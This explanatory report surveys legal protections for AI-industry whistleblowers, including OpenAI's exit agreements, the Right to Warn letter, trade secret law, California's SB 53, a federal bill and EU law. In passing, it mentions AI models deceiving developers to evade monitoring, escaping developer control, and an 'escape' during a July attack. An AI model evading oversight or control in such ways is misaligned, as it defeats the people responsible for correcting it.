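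On May 22 OpenAI went further than Altman's apology, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also told former staff in a memo that it would not enforce the clauses against recruiting its employees. Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI was releasing most of its former staff from the non-disparagement clauses, according to Gizmodo.

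OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested shares, but Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had confirmed giving his up. Most likely, he left expecting to lose them and OpenAI never carried out the threat. If the company kept its later promise, he still has a right to them. Even so, the threat had worked on most of his colleagues.

### What the reversal left in place

After the reversal, most former staff could criticise the company, but their duty of confidentiality stayed the same. Mutual clauses, under which the company and the former employee each promise not to criticise the other, also stayed in force. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may also know the most.

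OpenAI's promise about selling shares was weaker than its promise about owning them. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This statement was only a forecast, and it addressed former employees who join a competitor, not those who criticise OpenAI. Vox wanted a firm commitment that OpenAI would not exclude anyone from a sale for criticising it or refusing to sign.

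Former staff have since criticised OpenAI at length. Under the old clause, David Robinson could have lost his shares for publishing his essay. He seems to have left out unpublished test results, which is consistent with his confidentiality duty, although he may have had other reasons.

Suppose a former tester wants to publish three statements about a developer whose contract terms match OpenAI's in 2024: an opinion, a fact about procedure, and the material itself.

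| What the tester publishes | Does the confidentiality duty apply? | Does the non-disparagement clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests are inadequate" | Probably not, if the opinion rests on public facts | Yes |
| "They took a week" | Probably, if the company has not published it | Yes, if the tester presents it as a failing |
| "Here is the test set" | Yes, and the tester should have returned the documents | Probably not, since the questions themselves criticise nobody |

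Removing the non-disparagement clause lets the tester publish the first statement. It doesn't change whether the tester can publish the third, which is the most likely to do harm.

The confidentiality duty may still cover the second statement, because the length of a test is arguably an "operational procedure". This is so even though the public could learn something important from the statement and an attacker could do little with it. The tester could wait for the company to publish the schedule, or tell a government agency, which the release allowed. They could also publish the vaguer claim that testing was rushed, but readers would have less to check.

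A company might decide not to sue over a sentence like that, because suing would draw attention to the claim and come close to confirming it. But the tester can't be sure in advance whether the company will sue, and so may well say nothing.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The letter asked all developers of advanced AI for more than OpenAI had just given its former staff.

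It made four requests:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They should set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
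4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request. It had gone further in one respect by dropping its ban on criticism, whether or not the criticism concerned risk. But excluding a critic from a share sale would also hinder a vested benefit, and OpenAI had not firmly ruled that out.

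The fourth request was the most ambitious because it would make an exception to confidentiality. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, should try that first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go to the public. Under this rule, the tester who wanted to reveal that the tests took a week would have a good case if managers and the board had ignored the problem. Publishing the test set would be much harder to justify, since the tester could give the warning without it.

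A company could reasonably object that the fourth request leaves the employee to judge whether a channel is adequate and whether it has failed. An employee who judges wrongly could release something harmful, and the company could not undo the release. The signatories answered that companies could avoid this by building a channel that people trust. They also argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold developers accountable to the public.

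Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven of the thirteen gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

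None of the four people still at OpenAI gave their name. OpenAI could still dismiss them, so they had reason to be careful whatever happened to exit contracts. The anonymity of the two former employees is more telling, because OpenAI had announced the release of former staff. The two may have been worried about their shares, their future careers or something unrelated to OpenAI.

### Shares as a pressure and a conflict of interest

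Jacob Coxon also lost money by leaving Anthropic. He told Mills that staff had to stay for six months before any shares vested, and that he left two months short of that. He would have lost his shares even if he had left without criticizing the company. By contrast, Kokotajlo's shares had already vested, and OpenAI threatened to take them unless he promised to stay silent.

The prospect of a loss like Coxon's could lead an employee with serious concerns to stay two more months to collect the shares, and to stay quiet to keep the job. OpenAI once had a similar six-month wait but reportedly told staff in December 2025 that it would end it (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Without the wait, employees lose less money by leaving early, and more of those who leave will own part of OpenAI when they speak.

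Owning shares can either discourage people from warning about AI or encourage them to do so. A shareholder loses money if a warning frightens investors or leads to strict regulation. But a warning that AI is dangerously powerful can make the technology sound valuable, and sceptics sometimes dismiss such warnings as marketing.

Coxon answered that suspicion by telling Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He is right about Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could benefit if alarm about AI raised the value of the whole industry. This gives little reason to doubt him, because his posts also accused OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders's planned bill to pause AI development would probably make those shares worth less.

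Andrew Ho, another former OpenAI researcher, more clearly spoke against his own interest. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he left in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares, which he could not sell until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period passed. The morning after announcing his departure, he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised eligible colleagues to sell. He thought OpenAI's valuation could fall by half, which would cost him about $350,000.

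But Ho was also starting a company to sell AI developers training data for tasks that need judgement and are hard to check automatically. He told Roytburg that models are still weak at those tasks. He may well be right, and he said this belief was why he had left, but the claim would also help him sell the data.

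## What do trade secret law and general whistleblower law forbid and allow?

Trade secret law can make former employees liable for revealing an employer's secrets even if they refused to sign an exit agreement, and in some cases the disclosure is a crime. Other laws protect certain disclosures, including some that a contract forbids. In the United States, that protection depends mainly on who receives the information and whether it concerns a suspected violation of law.

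### The elements of a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended it so that owners can also sue in federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret, including methods, procedures and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

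The definition in the California Civil Code's *§ 3426.1* is nearly the same but leaves out the requirement that others can't readily find out the information. A company suing under California's act therefore doesn't have to prove this to meet the definition.

A former employee who left without any documents can still be liable for disclosing trade secrets. *Trade Secret—Defined*, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, treats facts an employee has memorised as trade secrets if they meet the definition, but excludes the employee's own skills.

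A model design usually meets both conditions, but the law protects only the part that is secret. OpenAI could not claim the idea of recurrent depth as a trade secret, because it was already published. Its decision to use the idea in Astra was probably a trade secret until The Information reported it, and the training recipe probably still is.

Part of an evaluation procedure often qualifies as a trade secret. For example, a developer may have a biology test with private questions and its own technique for bringing out a model's full ability. Both have economic value because a competitor could use them instead of paying to develop a test. The developer loses protection for anything it describes in a public safety report. It can share the test with an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, because the agreement is a reasonable measure to keep the secret.

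The fact that the developer skipped the test is much harder to fit into the definition. The company may have kept it quiet and may suffer if it comes out, but a rival can't use it to build a better model. The company's lawyers could answer that a rival might use the fact to win customers, or infer from it how soon a product will launch. This argument has some basis, because the federal definition includes value that others could get from the information's "disclosure or use". But it would make most bad news about a company a trade secret.

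### What the owner can do about a disclosure

A company that sues has to prove misappropriation, which under both acts includes disclosing a secret without consent by someone who knew, or had reason to know, that they had a duty to keep it confidential. The company doesn't have to prove that the person wanted money or meant harm. A former employee who publishes a training method as a warning can therefore be liable, just like one who sells it.

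Under the California Civil Code's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (2010), a court can order a person who misappropriates a trade secret to stop, and can award the company its losses and any gains the person made. Motive can affect the amount, because the court can add up to twice that sum if the misappropriation was "willful and malicious". Somebody who publishes a warning may have gained nothing, but the company's losses could still be very large if a rival used the method. A company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees, which should discourage some suits meant only to intimidate.

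According to the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the federal act also lets a judge in "extraordinary circumstances" have officers seize property, such as a laptop, without warning the person who holds it. The company must show, among other things, that the person would evade an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days.

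Under California Civil Code *§ 3426.7*, the state's trade secret act does not affect contract claims, so a company that loses a trade secret claim can still win one for breach of contract. For example, a developer could accept that the fact it skipped a test is not a trade secret, and instead sue the former employee who disclosed it for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### The immunity for confidential reports

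The 2016 act also gives individual whistleblowers, including contractors and consultants, immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

Suppose a tester has a document showing that her employer hid a failed biology test from a government customer, and the document also describes the company's secret test method. She can disclose it under the immunity if she meets three conditions:

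1. She gives it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
2. She does so in confidence.
3. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Before 2016, the exemption covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. It now covers reports to any American official, so the tester doesn't have to work out which agency is responsible. A report to Britain's AI Security Institute would not qualify, even though the institute tests frontier models. Neither would a report to METR, unless a court accepted it as an indirect report to an American official.

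The requirement to disclose in confidence matters most with legislators. A private meeting with a Senate investigator would probably meet it, but testimony in an open hearing probably would not, so a witness who wanted to describe a secret method would be safer doing so in private.

Because of the word "solely", the company could argue that the tester had another purpose if she also showed the document to a prospective employer or used it to bargain for a larger severance payment. But she only needs to suspect a violation, not prove one. Talking to a lawyer is often the most sensible first step, because the lawyer can judge whether the conduct is illegal and how much of the document an agency needs.

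The immunity also covers a complaint filed in court under seal, which keeps it from the public. If the tester sues her employer for retaliating against her report, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. But she is not protected for obtaining material illegally. She can hand over a document she received in her job, but not one she took by breaking into a manager's account.

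Even a valid claim of immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken company documents said he took them to give to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's suit at the outset, because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether the employee had any other use for them.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information, or refer to a policy document on reporting violations. An employer that fails to do this can still sue an employee it did not notify, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal act.

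The immunity has two large gaps for people worried about AI. One is that it doesn't cover the tester for posting the document online or giving it to a newspaper, even if the company broke the law.

The other gap concerns dangers that break no law. Suppose the company skipped the biology test, but no statute required the test and the company had never claimed to run it. A report to an official would not concern a suspected violation, however dangerous the model might be. If the company had told customers or investors that it tested every model, the tester could report a possible deception, but her protection would then depend on what the company had promised. Newer laws specifically for AI developers create some of the missing legal duties.

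The immunity's text also covers only trade secret law and does not mention contracts. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a person who reported wrongdoing, but a former employee can't be sure in advance that a court will do this.

### Limits on secrecy contracts

Other laws restrict secrecy contracts more directly. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to prevent such contact. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

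In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to their letter, which The Washington Post reported, OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The exit release that Vox published allowed former staff to report to agencies, so the allegation about consent presumably concerned other agreements. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the complaint seems to have become public.

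The rule covers a safety concern only if the concern also bears on securities law, for example because a company misled investors about its tests. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is broader. It forbids employers to prevent staff from reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law or regulation, or to retaliate against them for doing so. It covers reports to a government agency or to a manager with authority over the problem, but not to the press. It also exempts employers' rules that protect trade secrets, so an employee whose report contains a trade secret is less protected under this section, though the federal immunity may still apply.

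Labour law protects talk about working conditions. Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees who are not supervisors can act together to improve their conditions, which can include speaking to reporters. California also forbids employers to make staff keep quiet about working conditions, but does not allow staff to reveal trade secrets. Labour law is more likely to protect several testers who complain that a launch date forced them to work through the night than testers who complain that the rushed test missed a biological danger, because the second complaint is mostly about a risk to the public.

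In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not offer ordinary employees severance agreements with broad bans on criticism and disclosure. The Board often reverses such rulings when its membership changes, so this one may not last.

California's Business and Professions Code also voids nearly all non-compete clauses. A researcher can leave one developer and immediately join a rival, but still can't bring the first company's secrets along. Since companies can't easily block the move, they have more reason to sue over what the researcher may have taken.

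### What a journalist risks

A journalist who receives a secret usually faces less legal risk than the source, but the trade secret acts alone do not explain why. Under both the federal and California acts, people can be liable for disclosing a secret if they knew it came from someone with a duty to keep it, and a reporter who publishes a leaked model design normally knows this. Both acts also treat inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy as improper, so a reporter who presses a source for confidential files is in a weaker position than one who receives them unasked.

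Journalists' main protection is the First Amendment. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. The call concerned a public issue, and the host had played no part in recording it. The Court expressly left open whether this reasoning applies to trade secrets.

Lower courts have reached different results on whether to block publication of trade secrets. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that an order against posting code for unlocking DVDs could be compatible with free speech, because the code contributed little to public debate. An appeals court later lifted the order because the code had already spread too widely to be secret. A story about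 a skipped safety test is much easier to defend as publicly important than that code was, but a complete training recipe might not be.

The source, unlike the journalist, usually owes the company a contractual duty of confidentiality. The source also has more to lose, including a job and perhaps shares. Developers may therefore put more effort into finding the source than into suing the newspaper. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to let Apple force websites and an e-mail provider to reveal who had leaked its product plans. But an employer can question its own staff without a court's permission, as OpenAI did after the Astra leak.

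### When disclosure becomes a crime

Prosecutors must prove more about a person's intentions than a company does in a civil suit. For theft of trade secrets, they must show that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the offence would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the person intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison per count for theft and 15 for economic espionage.

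The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, depended on the difference between these two crimes. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer several months after the uploads began. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

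A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of each crime. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria wrote that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He had ruled earlier in the case that the law did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. He threw out the convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he copied the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme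 in late 2023, after the uploads had ended. The judge wrote that the evidence from those months "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

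A former employee who publishes a safety warning may know that the disclosure will hurt the company, but unlike Ding, she normally doesn't intend anybody to profit from its secrets. The judge in Ding's case found that intent the easiest point to decide. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the former employee sold the material, bet against the company's shares or took the method to a new job.

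A person who posts a secret training recipe online could in theory be guilty of economic espionage, even without expecting any profit, if they know that a foreign government would use it. After the Ding ruling, prosecutors would need solid evidence of that knowledge. But the ruling concerned secret copying and did not decide how a court would treat publication.

Export controls can apply even if nobody steals anything. US law restricts sending certain sensitive technology abroad, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Wilful violations are crimes. The rules mainly affect details of how the technology works and the material itself, such as chip designs. They hardly affect a statement that a company skipped a test. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but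 announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Technology that is already public generally falls outside export controls.

A company can't classify its own information. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it. A biology test that a developer designs alone is therefore not classified, but questions that a government agency supplies may be. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can restrict it even when a private person produces it. The trade secret immunity would not protect a former insider from a charge of revealing classified material.

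### Lawsuits over secrets taken to rivals

In recent lawsuits over AI work, technology companies mostly allege that employees took secrets to a competitor. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say such suits have become more common because competition for engineers is fierce and other kinds of intellectual property give AI technology limited protection.

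In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who had joined it, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that they took its trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple claims that a rare bug let one former employee keep access to its servers for weeks after he left. According to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

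OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations. They say Apple's case depends on its unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

On November 27, OpenAI filed counterclaims alleging that Apple had learned about an unreleased device and future hardware plans by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denied using him to get confidential information, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

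OpenAI also accused Apple of setting a trap for departing staff. According to CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*, OpenAI claims that Apple encourages employees to keep work files in personal accounts, then makes those who announce a move to a competitor leave the same day, before they can separate the company's files from their own. Apple answered that it trains staff to separate work files from personal ones and doesn't pursue people who retain files by accident. It also said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

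The dispute over personal accounts also matters to whistleblowers, although neither company's claims in this case concern a safety warning. A former employee who still has work files on a private phone gives the employer an easy claim, whatever that person later tells the public.

xAI has also sued over secrets that a former engineer allegedly took to a rival, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. By contrast, no AI developer seems to have publicly sued a former employee for publishing a safety concern. The court record may be incomplete, since a company could pursue such a claim in private arbitration.

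At least one former employee has instead sued an AI developer. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in a California state court. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety in developing its chatbot, Grok. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

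### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does but has wider exceptions. Article 5 protects disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression, including freedom of the media. It also protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if they acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct can include lawful behaviour, and the exception extends beyond confidential reports to officials. A separate EU directive on whistleblowers sets out when people can safely report to an employer, a regulator or the public.

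The United Kingdom adopted the directive's definition in 2018, and its courts recognise a public interest defence to breach of confidence. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, workers can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

British workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions: they must reasonably believe that what they say is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. Usually they must also have gone to the employer or a regulator first, or have a good reason not to, such as fear of retaliation. British law may therefore protect a tester who gives a newspaper evidence of a dangerous but lawful model, whereas the American immunity would not cover even a confidential report to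 an official.

### One fact and five recipients

Suppose a former employee of a California developer knows that the company released a model without running its biology test. No law required the test, but the company had told investors that it ran the test on every model. The former employee took no documents and is bound by a confidentiality agreement like OpenAI's.

| Recipient | Trade secret law | Confidentiality agreement |
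|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer, about possible fraud | Immune, if she speaks in confidence | Little practical risk, though the immunity does not mention contracts |
| An SEC official, in confidence | Immune | Rule 21F-17 forbids the company to use the agreement to stop her |
| An outside evaluator | Probably no immunity, but the fact is probably not a trade secret | Probably a breach, unless the company authorised the conversation |
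| A journalist | No immunity, but the fact is probably not a trade secret | Probably a breach by her; the journalist never signed it |
| A rival developer | No immunity, but the fact is probably not a trade secret | Probably a breach |

If she also revealed how the test works, she would probably be disclosing a trade secret. She could still tell the lawyer or the SEC, as long as the detail served her report. Telling the evaluator, the journalist or the rival would be riskier, and giving the rival the method to use commercially could be a crime.

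If the company had not made its statement to investors, she might have no violation of law to report, and the immunity might not cover even her disclosures to the lawyer and the SEC official. The bare fact would still probably not be a trade secret, so the company's best claim against her would be for breach of contract.

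## What do the laws written for AI whistleblowers add?

General whistleblower law gives little protection to an insider who reports a danger that breaks no law. Legislators have tried to fill this gap by giving AI developers new legal duties, so that more of what goes wrong counts as a violation. They have also protected some reports of dangers that break no law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, does both. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but it is still a bill.

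| | SB 53 (California) | The federal bill | The European directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Staff responsible for the most serious risks; any employee, if the report concerns a violation of law | Anyone who works for a business | Anyone who learned of the breach through work |
| Former staff and contractors? | The text mentions neither | Both | Both |
| What can they report? | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of law | Weak security around advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | A breach of the AI Act or of many other EU laws |
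| To whom? | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company; any government agency, for a violation | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company | The company's own channel, a national authority, or the EU's AI Office |
| Can they publish? | No protection | No protection | Protection under certain conditions |
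| What is the remedy? | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | National law decides, but the employer must justify its action |

### California's covered employees

Only a "covered employee" can report a catastrophic risk under SB 53. In the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

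LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad and a narrow reading of this definition. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights, so the definition might include a large share of a company's staff. A court could also limit it to the few safety researchers who work on catastrophic risks. According to LawAI, contractors are not covered, though developers often hire them for red-teaming.

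A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

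The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a risk of 40 deaths and 20 serious injuries would meet it. But testers can rarely estimate casualties, and LawAI expects the threshold to deter people from reporting. It also excludes any cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large, and even hundreds of deaths if they are spread over separate incidents.

SB 53's requirements for developers may help whistleblowers more than its whistleblower protections do. California already protected every employee who reported a violation of law to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 created many more violations to report. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents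 to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If one of the larger companies skips a biology test that its framework promised, any employee can now report this to the Attorney General without having to estimate how many people might die. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidential reports to officials should also apply, because the report concerns a violation. However, each company writes its own framework, and employees have less to report if it is vague.

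According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to face the stricter duties. More companies have presumably qualified since.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires larger developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. A rule like this makes it less likely that a board will learn of a problem only by chance, as OpenAI's board reportedly did with the India trial.

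The channel's anonymity may be weak. LawAI points out that the law does not forbid a company from looking for the person who reported, and if only a small safety team can use the channel, there are few suspects. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but to be protected from retaliation she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company dismissed her.

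An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating during the case, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff from speaking up. These remedies are much more serious than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at $10,000 per violation at most. Other breaches of SB 53 can carry fines of up to $1 million.

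What happens after a report is less clear. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger involves no violation of law. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from companies but is not a listed recipient of employees' warnings about catastrophic risk. The term "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress.

### The late amendments

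In March 2025, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for public computing power. Legislators added the transparency rules later. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

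Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the law's definition of a covered employee "unprecedented". It is less convincing when it describes the law as protecting staff who "warn the public", which the final text does not do, and when it criticizes the law for lacking a set of remedies.

The case for the final text does not justify giving a contractor who tests models for dangerous capabilities less protection than an employee who does the same work. One can argue that every employee can still report violations, and that the narrower group is best placed to judge a catastrophic risk. LawAI considers the narrower scope an advantage because it should produce better-informed reports.

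### The federal bill

Grassley's bill covers current and former employees and contractors and has no casualty threshold. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system "by theft or other means". An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

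Sayidali and colleagues use the July attack on Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned an official. SB 53 might not have protected the employee either, unless they expected enormous damage or could identify a violation. The federal bill would probably cover such a warning if the employee reasonably believed that the company was ignoring the danger. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly e-mailed executives about poor monitoring would also have a good case under the bill, because it protects internal reports and the executives reportedly chose to keep testing quickly.

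Even supporters have criticised the phrase about an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defence. Their concern seems slightly overstated, since the bill also protects a person who *reasonably believes* that the response was inadequate. But someone who reports a danger on the day she finds it may not yet have a response to complain about.

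No contract could waive the bill's protections or force a person into arbitration first. This would matter at OpenAI, whose arbitration agreement covers disputes about whistleblowing. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill sets two deadlines for suing, six years after the retaliation and three years after learning of the relevant facts, with a limit of ten years. It doesn't specify which deadline applies, but the ten-year limit would only matter if the later one did.

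It is also unclear whether double back pay would include unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

Three Republicans and three Democrats were the bill's original sponsors in the Senate. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

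In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill has little time left in the current Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The amendment remains a possible route, because lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the defence bill on December 1. A new bill may also have an experienced advocate in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has just won a seat in the House.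 He proposes federal AI whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Europe and the conditions for going public

The European directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including former staff, contractors, volunteers and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 lacks this second protection, because both partners in San Francisco Bay Area couples often work in AI.

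A report has to concern a breach, but the AI Act imposes many duties that a company could breach. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A European tester whose company skipped its evaluations could therefore report a breach even if the company had never promised to run them.

A person can go public and keep the directive's protection in any of three situations:

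1. She reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action in time (normally three months).
2. She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
3. She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

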